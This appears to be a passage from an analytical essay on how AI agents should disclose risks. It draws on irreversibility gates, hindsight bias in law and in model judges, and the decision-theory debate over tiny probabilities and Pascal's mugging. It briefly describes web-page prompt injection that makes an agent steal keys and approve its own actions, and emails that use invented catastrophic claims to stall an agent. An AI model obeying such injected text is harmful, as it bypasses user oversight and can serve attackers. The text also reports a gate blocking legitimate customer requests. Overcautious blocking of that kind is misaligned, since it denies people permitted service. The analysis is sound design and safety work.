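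The gate blocked deletions, rollbacks and similar actions until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed the action a second time. Mao and colleagues tried it on two models, each running in four agent programs. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. The agents still accepted false blame in 23% of runs, so the gate could prevent damage even when an agent had drawn the wrong conclusion. A written rule requiring the same kind of evidence did almost as well, with damage in 13.2% of runs. But every accusation in the test was false, so the results don't show how often the gate would have delayed an urgent correction.

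A gate also needs a way to tell which actions are irreversible. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft system for supervising web agents, developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without asking, because scrolling is never irreversible, but it has to ask the user before uploading a file, which always is. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a separate language model decides whether that particular click needs approval.

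None of 24 simulated attacks on the system succeeded with its default settings. That result can't be attributed to the gate alone, because the agent also ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords. When the researchers switched the protections off, text hidden in web pages could get the agent to steal private keys, and even to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, which would leave the gate offering little protection.

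Twelve people also tried the system. They generally wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Two preferred more approval requests than were strictly needed. A designer who labels too many actions as irreversible will bring back the excessive warnings that a materiality threshold was supposed to prevent.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests reversibility more systematically. Before each action that would change something, its program uses hand-written rules for each tool to search for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. An exact reversal scores close to 1, one that leaves a cancellation fee or other loss scores less, and an action with irreversible effects on the outside world scores 0. The program blocks any action that scores below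 0.80.

The program improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but mostly hurt performance in retail and among stronger models. The actions it blocked most often included returning and exchanging delivered goods, which customers may reasonably request. On the airline tasks, the full program did about as well as a version with so few usable rules that it blocked almost every change. The scores measured whether agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the program prevented, so its value for safety remains unknown.

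These results suggest that irreversibility alone is a poor reason to refuse an action. People often want things done that can't be undone, such as sending a letter or paying a bill. An agent has the most reason to stop when an action is irreversible and something important about it is still in doubt. In that case, asking the principal is usually better than refusing.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a pause of this kind. They note that an early irreversible step in a long task can limit every later correction. The agent would state the consequences and ask for explicit approval before taking a binding or high-impact action that the user hasn't clearly approved. A policy tied to particular tools, rather than the agent's own reading of the request, would determine which actions count as high-impact. Their wider system also makes agents pause when information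 is missing or they can't verify an assumption.

In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the system blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. It scored between 75% and 92% for usability in scenarios where the agent had permission to proceed. Blocking nine in ten hazardous actions would be a large gain for a single task. If the system worked equally well against every cause of ruin, it would reduce the chance of ruin over a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million risk, from 63% to about 10%.

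## A standard applied after the event

A gate that blocks nine in ten hazardous actions still lets some through. When one of them does damage, anyone who asks whether the agent should have reported the danger will already know the outcome. In securities law, materiality should depend on how likely the event looked when the company spoke. But shareholders rarely sue over a risk that never materialized, so judges and juries usually estimate the probability of an event after it has happened.

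The judges who developed the test knew about this problem. *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) quotes the trial judge in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, who wanted a conservative standard of materiality partly because investors bring many of these suits "on the basis of hindsight". When he ruled that the first drill hole was immaterial, everyone in court already knew it had led to a rich ore body.

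### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once it is known to have happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result gave the British about a 34% chance of winning, while readers told that the British had won gave them about 57%. When he told other groups that the war had ended differently, they gave that ending a higher probability. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result made little difference.

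*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the bias on a legal rule that works like the product reading. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator to watch the river all winter and raise the bridge if a flood threatened.

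One group heard evidence presented as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard parallel evidence, read by the same actors, presented as a trial. In their version, the city had hired nobody, ice and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. All the groups were supposed to decide by comparing their estimate of the flood's probability with a critical percentage derived from Hand's formula.

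In the planning hearing, 24% of participants wanted the city to hire an operator, while 56.9% of those in the trials said it should have hired one, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. The trial groups also estimated a higher chance of a flood. In one trial group, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways things could have gone, but this made no significant difference.

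Kneer and Skoczeń found the same pattern in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In the first, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that a storm "nobody saw coming" killed a worker and his two children. The second group rated the flood as more likely and the farmer as more negligent. The gap was much smaller when the same participants judged both endings, which suggests that people wouldn't defend the difference on reflection.

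Hindsight bias is not uniform, and people can sometimes correct it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable than before. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But those who began with a hindsight judgement lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when the researchers asked for a foresight judgement. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, also considers an instruction to jurors a promising remedy, although the one in the drawbridge study failed.

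### A fiftyfold mistake

If the agent counts only what the software firm can lose, the water-plant risk has an expected loss of $200,000, and the agent says nothing. Suppose the plants then fail. If a reviewer remembers the 0.1% risk as 5%, the expected loss becomes $10 million and the agent's silence looks like a clear breach. Overstating the probability fiftyfold overstates the expected loss by the same factor, and a tenfold mistake would have been enough to reach the $2 million threshold.

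The 5% is only an illustration, because these experiments did not measure the bias for risks this small. In Fischhoff's experiment, the bias raised the estimated chance of a British victory by 23 percentage points, and adding 23 points to 0.1% would multiply it more than 200 times. In odds, however, the same shift is a factor of about 2.6, which would raise the water plants' 0.1% to 0.26% and the expected loss to about $500,000, still well below the threshold. Experiments with middling probabilities can't show which extrapolation is right, though other research has found that the bias grows with the severity of the harm.

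A reviewer who weighs the facts without multiplying probability by magnitude has the same difficulty. Gulati and colleagues explain that when people learn an outcome, they also learn why it happened, and they can't set that knowledge aside. If a software company takes too long to add voice recognition to a word processor, observers infer that voice recognition is hard and then assume the managers already knew that. After the water plants fail, an engineer will see the line of code that changed the chlorine pumps as an obvious warning, although it was one of several hundred changes when the agent read it.

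*Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can still be fair evidence about the earlier decision. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the agent's analysis was sound and the risk was 0.1%. She allows a 1% chance that the analysis was careless and the risk was 10%. If the plants fail, the two explanations become about equally likely, because failure is a hundred times more likely if the analysis was careless, so she would be right to examine the agent's work closely.

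But inferring fault from an accident can also do harm. Pelled's *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias* compares courts that treat an accident as evidence of fault with courts that ignore it. When precautions aren't very effective, people already take too much care because they are uncertain what courts will decide, and they take even more when courts infer fault from the accident.

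### Fraud by hindsight

In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a shareholder of Chase Manhattan Bank's parent company argued that the company's earlier reports must have been misleading because some of its loans had gone bad. Judge Friendly rejected the complaint as "alleging fraud by hindsight", and his phrase gave the courts' worry about hindsight its usual name. Under the doctrine that grew from it, investors must point to evidence from the time of the statement, such as an internal memo that contradicts what the company said.

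Gulati and colleagues asked whether judges use the doctrine to correct the bias or to dismiss weak cases early. They examined more than 300 securities class action opinions from 1978 to 2002 that used Friendly's phrase, and concluded that judges use the doctrine mainly to manage cases.

Judges apply it mostly when deciding whether a complaint can go forward. A failed forecast is most informative at that stage, because the court has seen little other evidence. Judges also apply it almost entirely to *scienter*, the speaker's extreme recklessness or intent to deceive, and almost never to materiality. Materiality needs the correction more, because hindsight directly affects whether an early warning looks important, while a finding of intent requires a further step from "they should have known" to "they knew". But a judge who finds no intent can dismiss the case against a manager, whereas a finding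 that one event was immaterial leaves the investors with all the other events they listed.

The best-known protection against hindsight in securities law does little for materiality, the part of the law that an agent's designer would borrow. Other areas of law have better protections, because they change the question instead of asking people to ignore the outcome. In malpractice cases, courts ask whether the doctor followed customary practice. Courts also keep juries from hearing about repairs the defendant made after an accident, since jurors might treat the repairs as an admission that the danger was obvious. A reviewer could similarly ask whether the agent ran the required checks, and the answer wouldn't depend on whether the plants failed.

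Congress added a different protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its *safe harbour* protects a company's forecasts from private lawsuits if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Either way, a court doesn't have to reconstruct how probable the bad outcome once seemed. The safe harbour doesn't bind the SEC or cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for its prospectus.

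### Lawsuits that follow disasters

When a company's share price collapses after a disaster, its investors have a loss to sue over and a reason to reread its old statements. Lawyers call the resulting suits event-driven litigation. Park cites a finding by the law professor Emily Strauss that 16.5% of securities class actions filed from 2010 to 2015 concerned misconduct that mainly hurt people other than shareholders. Courts were less likely to dismiss these cases than the average securities suit, and the cases settled for more.

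In *Disasters and Disclosures* (2019), Donald Langevoort, one of the three scholars who studied Friendly's doctrine, examined fraud suits that followed corporate catastrophes. According to Park, he found that courts had reached opposite conclusions about similar assurances of safety and compliance. A company drafting such an assurance therefore can't easily tell how a court will read it after an accident.

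The suit against Facebook concerned a risk that had already occurred. In 2015, the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had acquired data on more than 30 million Facebook users (Terrell, 2025, *Triggers and Risks*). Facebook's share price hardly moved. In its annual report of February 2017, Facebook warned that someone might misuse its users' data but did not mention Cambridge Analytica. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the firm had kept some of the data and used it to help Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Facebook's shares fell sharply, and investors began suing that month.

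The trial court dismissed the investors' complaints, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2023 that the risk warning could be misleading because it left out the earlier misuse. The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's appeal but dismissed the case on November 22, 2024, without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

This ruling depends less on hindsight than it may seem, because it concerns something Facebook already knew in 2017. An agent's designer could adopt the same principle. If an earlier version of the update has already stopped the pumps at one plant, an agent that reports only that the update "could" affect pumps is telling a half-truth.

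Hindsight has more influence on whether a court finds the omitted fact important. The Ninth Circuit had ruled similarly in 2021 against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had hidden a flaw that exposed private profile data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet argued that the flaw wasn't material, partly because nobody had shown that any particular user's data was misused. The court pointed to the fall in Alphabet's share price after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw. That fall is good evidence that investors cared in October 2018, but weaker evidence of what managers should have expected in April, because investors were also reacting to the cover-up. In Facebook's case, investors ignored the first reports of a data leak, and the share price fell only after later ones.

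### What companies learn from this

A company that expects people to judge its warnings in hindsight can easily protect itself by warning about everything, so that whatever goes wrong is somewhere on the list. The safe harbour encourages this by rewarding cautionary statements, although its requirement that they be "meaningful" should exclude boilerplate. Anthropic's list of risk factors runs to 69,800 words.

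The company can also avoid writing estimates down. In Alphabet's case, an internal memo predicted that disclosing the flaw would "likely trigger" the interest of regulators. After the story leaked, the memo helped investors show that managers had known what was at stake. Managers elsewhere could learn from this either to disclose such problems promptly or to avoid writing such memos. Vale's recorded estimate of its dam's chance of collapse also became evidence against it.

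These habits leave the reader with many warnings and few numbers. An investor can partly make up for this by reading analysts' reports, but a principal with a few minutes to approve an update usually has only what the agent provides.

### Disasters too large for a court

For ordinary harms, the bias should make companies too careful, because courts blame them for risks that were reasonable to take. But most decisions that risk a catastrophe never reach court. Suppose 1,000 firms each push an update with a 0.1% chance of disabling water plants, and none of them warns anyone. On average, one update fails and ends up in court. The other 999 decisions were just as risky, but no judge will examine those decisions, because investors who lost no money have no fraud claim. If the risk is one in a million, even 1,000 careless firms will probably never produce a case.

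A jury that remembers the risk as 5% might be more eager to punish the software firm. But a harsh verdict can't make up for the missing ones, because the firm can't pay more than its assets are worth.

Courts also improve their rules over many cases. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the law's best protections against hindsight may have taken generations and thousands of cases to develop, as judges learned from past mistakes. Nobody would want to develop a standard for AI catastrophes through repeated catastrophes. A disaster that destroyed a country's institutions or killed everyone would also leave no court to apply or revise the standard.

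### Grading an agent by what happened

A developer who trains an agent to make good disclosures needs to grade them, and the outcome is the easiest thing to check. The agent loses points if it stays silent and something breaks, or if it warns and nothing breaks. This works tolerably for frequent failures, but for rare ones, what the agent learns depends on which cases the developer reviews.

If the developer grades every action, the agent will probably learn not to give warnings. Over 10,000 actions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, there is a 99% chance that no disaster occurs. If none occurs, every warning counts as a false alarm, including those any sensible principal would have wanted.

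If the developer reviews only actions that ended in an incident, as courts mostly do, the sample will include only cases where harm followed the agent's failure to warn, and none where a warning proved unnecessary. The review therefore never penalizes unnecessary warnings, and the agent will learn to attach a warning to everything. A grader with hindsight bias will strengthen this effect by finding signs of danger that the agent supposedly should have noticed.

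These predictions come from how the grading works, not from experiments, and the closest evidence is weak. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run a simulated company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040, while the same model, acting as judge, scored its decisions. In one of four runs, a team of critics set numerical stopping conditions for every project. The company spent fifty simulated years on small manual trials and never built a product, yet it received the highest average score for the periods that the judge compared with real history. Ghosh attributes this to scoring that penalised bold claims more than missed opportunities. But this was a single run about business strategy, and nobody trained a model on the scores.

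### Hindsight in model judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models, so it matters whether these judges have the same bias. Older models showed many human-like errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each in at least some of them.

Newer models seem able to correct for hindsight when asked to. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely various outcomes of 90 everyday situations were, then told them an outcome and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. Four configurations (GPT-6.1 sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings) gave slightly lower probabilities than before, as if overcorrecting. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates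 rose by about four percentage points for Sonnet and one for Flash at its higher setting. These shifts are smaller than those in the human experiments, but the situations were mundane and the models may have seen them in training.

The outcome has a clearer effect on the harder task of grading an agent's conduct. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had model judges rate how well agents had worked while writing software tests. The researchers also ran hidden checks of whether each test detected its target bug. When given no results, the main judge, Qwen3-32B, rated a successful piece of work above an unsuccessful one about 73% of the time. This rate rose by about ten percentage points when the researchers told it how the submitted test had performed in an initial run. Showing it the correct solution to the bug, or hiding the output of the agent's tools,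 had no clear effect.

Knowing the result made the judge better at identifying successful work. But the researchers had asked it to rate the quality of the agent's work, and its ratings now partly reflected the result. Such a judge would favor an agent that took a reckless risk and happened to succeed.

Later information can also correct a judge's mistakes. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), model judges ranked an agent's actions differently as they saw more of what followed, and the average action moved 3.3 places once they had seen everything. In one task, a judge gave low scores to early steps the agent had to complete before heating a mug, then raised those scores after seeing how the steps fitted together. A reviewer who never sees outcomes would miss such corrections.

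### Writing the estimate down first

The obvious remedy is to make the agent record its estimate before it acts, and then to score many such estimates together. Nobody has to remember how the risk looked, because the estimate is in the log. Experiments give this remedy some support. Kneer and Skoczeń found that people who estimated the flood risk before learning the outcome showed somewhat less bias. Bias fell most when an expert stated how probable the flood had been before it happened, and a trustworthy log could provide that information.

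The agent has to write the log at the time, because a later account may reveal the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares hospital case histories written after doctors knew the diagnosis with reconstructions from records made when the patient arrived. Models found the diagnosis much more easily from the later histories, even though these weren't supposed to reveal it. An agent's summary of its reasoning, written after the plants fail, could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

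A log also proves only what the agent believed. If the agent carelessly recorded a risk of one in a million, someone still has to decide whether it should have known better, and hindsight can bias that judgement. A developer has an advantage over a court here, because jurors know that something went wrong, while a developer can give a fresh model the log without the outcome, mixed in with logs from actions that went well. The model needs to be capable, though. Of the five model judges that Yan and colleagues tested without showing them results, only the largest clearly added information beyond the initial test result and the cost of the work.

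Scoring the logs works well for common harms. If an agent gives each of 1,000 updates a 5% chance of rework, about 50 should need it. If the agent had logged 2.5% instead, it would have predicted 25, and the developer could easily see the mistake. Hindsight about any one update has little effect because no single outcome matters much.

If each update has a 0.1% chance of failure, 1,000 updates will produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they produce none. In that case, an agent that logged 0.01% will look more accurate than one that correctly logged 0.1%. The developer would need about 10,000 updates to expect ten failures, which at $5 billion each would cost the public $50 billion.

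Common scoring rules also give agents little reason to get small probabilities right. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. On average, a wrong estimate adds the square of its distance from the true probability. Logging 2.5% for a true risk of 5% adds 0.000625. Logging zero for a true risk of 0.1% adds 0.000001, which is 1/625 as much, although that mistake could leave 400 towns without a warning. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero, but only after the disaster has happened.

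A developer could get more data by pooling different kinds of rare events. If an agent has logged a 0.1% risk 100,000 times, about 100 of those events should occur, and most will be minor faults such as a mistyped setting. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent's low risk estimates are accurate overall. But minor faults may have little in common with the causes of a failure that stops 400 plants at once. An agent that estimated the risk of 99,999 minor faults correctly but put the water-plant risk a hundred times too low would still score almost perfectly.

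## Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If an agent logs a risk of zero when the true risk is one in a billion, its developer will probably never find out. For most harms the error hardly matters, because at those odds even the $5 billion water-plant failure has an expected loss of only $5. But if the harm is the death of everyone alive, the error is large. At $10 million a life, the loss of 8 billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected loss of $80 million.

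Suppose the agent counts everyone's losses, without a cap, and must report any expected loss above $2 million. Dividing $2 million by $80 quadrillion, the loss if everyone died, gives one in 40 billion. The agent must report any action with more than that chance of killing everyone.

Nobody can show that an ordinary action falls below that line of one in 40 billion. Under the statistical rule for clean test runs, it would take about 120 billion runs without a failure. Arguments don't help much either. Suppose an engineer is 99.9% sure of her reasons for thinking that a routine database change can't cause human extinction. She also has to believe that, if her reasons are wrong, the chance of extinction is below one in 40 million. She may well believe that, but she can't check it. For example, the change could corrupt a hospital's records and hide the first cases of an epidemic. That is far-fetched,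 but the combined probability of many such scenarios could still exceed one in 40 billion.

So the agent has to flag nearly everything it does, and the principal gets the flood of warnings that the threshold was meant to prevent. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. To exclude one-in-a-million chances of extinction, the designer would have to set it at $80 billion, and the agent could then stay silent about an update that was certain to cause the $5 billion failure. These figures also include only people alive today. If future generations count too, an even smaller chance of extinction would require a warning.

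### Fanaticism

*Fanaticism* is the view that any chance of an enormous enough outcome, however tiny, can outweigh any ordinary outcome. As *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain. The equivalent for harms is that a chance ε of a large enough harm is worse than any given harm that is certain to happen.

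Wilkinson opens with a donor who has $2,000 and can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Anyone who maximises expected value has to fund it, even at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion feels wrong to him, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

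*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the simplest argument for it. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ tries, so you will almost certainly die that night.

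The same argument works for harms:

1. Start with a harm that is certain, such as one death.
2. Assume that a large enough increase in a harm can always make up for a 0.1% cut in its probability. Then some larger harm with probability 0.999 is worse than the certain death.
3. By the same assumption, some still larger harm with probability 0.999² is worse than that one.
4. After about 13,800 steps, the probability is below one in a million.
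5. If each prospect is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first. So a chance of less than one in a million of some vast harm is worse than a certain death.

Wilkinson calls the assumption in step 2 Minimal Trade-Offs. Step 5 relies on *transitivity*, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Neither principle involves expected value, so refusing to multiply probability by magnitude isn't enough to avoid the conclusion.

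The argument has a gap when the harm is counted in living people. Starting from one death, nine tenfold increases reach a billion deaths while the probability is still above 99%, but one more would exceed the world's population. A rule that counts only the living is therefore not strictly fanatical. It comes close, though, because someone who multiplies probability by magnitude will also accept trades that lower the probability far more than the devil's do. For instance, they will agree that a one-in-five chance of ten deaths is worse than one certain death. Nine such trades lead to a one-in-two-million chance of a billion deaths, which on the product reading is about 500 times worse than the original death.

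Wilkinson concedes that a reader might reject Minimal Trade-Offs and feel that little has been lost, so his next argument is meant for that reader. Suppose you think no harm with a one-in-a-million chance could be worse than one certain death. Could it be worse than a certain broken arm? If so, your ranking changes when both harms are scaled up in proportion, although the structure of the choice is the same. If not, and if your answer is the same for every certain harm, however trivial, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities such that a stubbed toe at the higher one is at least as bad as any massacre at the lower one.

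He also thinks intuition is a poor guide here, and cites experiments. Many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another study, subjects refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This weakens the case against fanaticism, since people who round 1% down to zero will find it absurd to worry about one in a million. It is also a problem for anyone designing warnings, because the principal who reads them may round small risks down to zero too.

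### Reckless, timid or going in circles

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features, and any of the three would make a disclosure rule bad.

Beckstead and Thomas call fanaticism *recklessness*. A reckless agent follows the uncapped product rule, so it reports any danger, however unlikely, if the harm would be big enough. The problem gets worse if a harm might be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite one, and they expect the same trouble with infinite harms. An agent that gave any credence to eternal torment would have to rank it above the risk to the water plants in every report.

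A reckless agent can also be led to pay money for no benefit. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ happy lives if that takes *n* flips. The expected winnings are infinite but every actual result is finite, so a reckless agent would always rather play again than keep its result. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes such a player who owns a slightly better version of the game. Once they see their result, they will pay $100 to swap it for a new play of the ordinary version. They foresee this, so they pay $50 in advance to prevent the swap, though they could have kept the better game for free by refusing both offers.

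For a *timid* agent, some slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in harm, however large. Such an agent might report a 1.01-in-a-million chance of a million deaths but not a 0.99-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend for harms than for benefits. With harms, it amounts to extreme risk-seeking, because a timid agent will risk a vastly worse disaster to make disaster slightly less likely.

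The remaining option is to give up transitivity. The agent can then agree that every step in the devil's series makes things worse and still deny that the last prospect is worse than the first. But the agent has to put some warning at the top of its report, and if its ranking is circular, it will consider another warning more urgent than whichever one it puts there. A single threshold wouldn't work either, since it assumes that all the dangers can be ranked on one scale.

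Beckstead and Thomas don't examine this last option in depth. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the full intuition against fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which only forbids circular rankings. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive, and it seems to be. A designer doesn't have to settle it, because reckless disclosure fails for the more practical reason that anybody can make up an enormous harm.

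### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger stops Blaise Pascal, realises he has forgotten his gun, and offers a deal instead. The mugger promises that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will return the next day with much more than the 10 livres in it.

Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back. The mugger raises the offer to 20,000. Pascal reasonably replies that this is far less likely, since he doubts the man has that much money.

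Then the mugger says he has magical powers from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal estimates a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the deal worth about 100 days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal made a mistake, it was naming a probability that would stay the same whatever the mugger promised.

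An AI agent reads emails, web pages and support tickets that strangers may have written. Suppose one email warns that installing the water-plant update will set off events that kill everyone on Earth. If the agent gives this a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected loss is $80 million, 40 times the threshold, and the agent has to stop and report. If the update also fixes a security flaw, the sender may be an attacker who wants a few more days to exploit it. The email is free to send, and if it doesn't work, the attacker can send another that claims a higher death toll.

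In another version, the mugger threatens to torture huge numbers of simulated people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that committing to ignore all blackmail solves that version but not Bostrom's, in which the mugger offers a reward. The email about the update looks like a safety report, not a threat or an offer, and an agent that ignored every safety report from a stranger would miss the real ones.

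A Pascal's mugger would be more persuasive without claims of magic. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub persuades a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. An agent could easily fall for a similar argument. A sender might claim that a delay at one water company would slightly weaken public trust in software, which would slightly slow the next vaccine programme. Because each step is believable, a filter for outlandish claims wouldn't catch the argument.

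The agent could sensibly answer that *not* installing the update might also kill everyone, for reasons just as easy to invent, so the two stories cancel out. But the attacker supplies only one story, so the agent would have to invent the other itself. It would also have to judge their probabilities equal to within about one in 40 billion, or the difference in expected harm would exceed the threshold.

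In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates when he plans for the next mugging. A designer can also plan this way, by changing the rule before any such email arrives.

### A probability floor

The most popular change is a *probability floor*, a level below which the agent treats a probability as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested one in 1714 to deal with the St. Petersburg game. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that people are allowed to ignore small probabilities but don't have to.

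Kosonen collects some of the probabilities below which people have proposed ignoring a risk. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet arrived at one in 144,768 by comparing the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion. The table shows what each threshold would leave out if the harm were the death of everyone alive. It also includes one in a million as a round figure.

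| Floor | Proposed by | Expected deaths just below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | 800,000 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | 55,000 |
| 1 in a million | (round figure) | 8,000 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 0.000004 |

Monton's probability floor is just high enough that Pascal would keep his wallet. But it would never change what the agent reports, because the $2 million threshold already excludes any harm less likely than one in 40 billion.

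A floor of one in a million would stop most of the silly warnings. It would also make the agent ignore a chance just under one in a million of killing 8 billion people, which is nearly 8,000 expected deaths. The same agent would have to report a 25% chance of killing one person. With Buffon's floor of one in 10,000, the agent could ignore nearly 800,000 expected deaths. A floor of one in a billion would reduce that to about eight per action, but if agents took a billion independent actions with that risk, they would more likely than not kill everyone.

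The floor also removes distinctions the agent needs. Suppose it can install the update in two ways, one with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and the other with a 0.1-in-a-million chance. Both chances count as zero, so the agent will choose the riskier way if it saves a dollar, even though that adds 6,400 expected deaths. Some defenders would use the ignored probabilities to break ties, but these options aren't tied, because one is a dollar cheaper.

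Monton's main argument for ignoring probabilities below some floor is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but one life is too short for the rare, large gains to be likely. Wilkinson answers that this may suit personal choices but not moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people. His answer fits AI agents better than it fits people, because copies of one model may face the same kind of decision millions of times, and a floor written into the model would apply to all of them. Monton also lets each person choose their own floor, within reason. That seems fair for risks to oneself, but a principal who sets an agent's floor is choosing for other people the agent could harm.

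Smith argues that no rule for real decision-makers can demand perfect precision, so if they may ignore a probability of zero, they must also be allowed to ignore one within some margin ε of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too, so decision-makers could ignore probabilities up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability.

The most promising defence, in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, separates known chances from guesses. A gambler at a well-run casino knows the odds on the roulette wheel, but someone who puts the chance that a mugger has magic powers at "one in a quadrillion" is only expressing how little anyone knows. Evidence is rarely precise enough to distinguish one in a quadrillion from one in a trillion, so people may sometimes ignore probabilities too small for their evidence to resolve. This makes the floor less arbitrary,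 because the quality of the evidence determines where it lies.

For an agent, though, this sets the threshold for ignoring a probability highest where the evidence is worst. If the firm's evidence about an untested pump controller is too weak to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 1,000, the agent could round the whole range down to zero. This would excuse silence about the least understood dangers, as Park's condition for fraud liability would.

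### How the agent groups events

Whether a risk falls below a probability floor depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The water plants have a 0.1% chance of failing, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million floor. But an agent could split this risk by which of the 400 plants fails first and in which hour of the day. Each of the 9,600 resulting scenarios has a chance of about one in 10 million, so if the agent applies the floor to each one separately, it ignores them all.

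*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* calls it "mad" to ignore a high total risk of human extinction in this way, but says it is hard to see how a simple floor can avoid doing so. Grouping equally good or bad outcomes doesn't help much, because two outcomes are rarely exactly equal. For example, each extra second that civilisation lasts may add a little value.

Assessing a risk separately for each potential victim causes the same problem. Kosonen imagines someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, yet the bullet will probably hit somebody. Similarly, suppose an update is certain to poison one of the 10 million people the plants serve. Each person's risk is one in 10 million, so an agent that considered people one at a time would find nothing to report.

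Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each bad one, adds up the probability of all outcomes at least that bad. It ignores the outcome only if that total is below the floor. The chance of losing $5 billion or more at the water plants is 0.1% however the outcomes are divided, so the agent has to count it.

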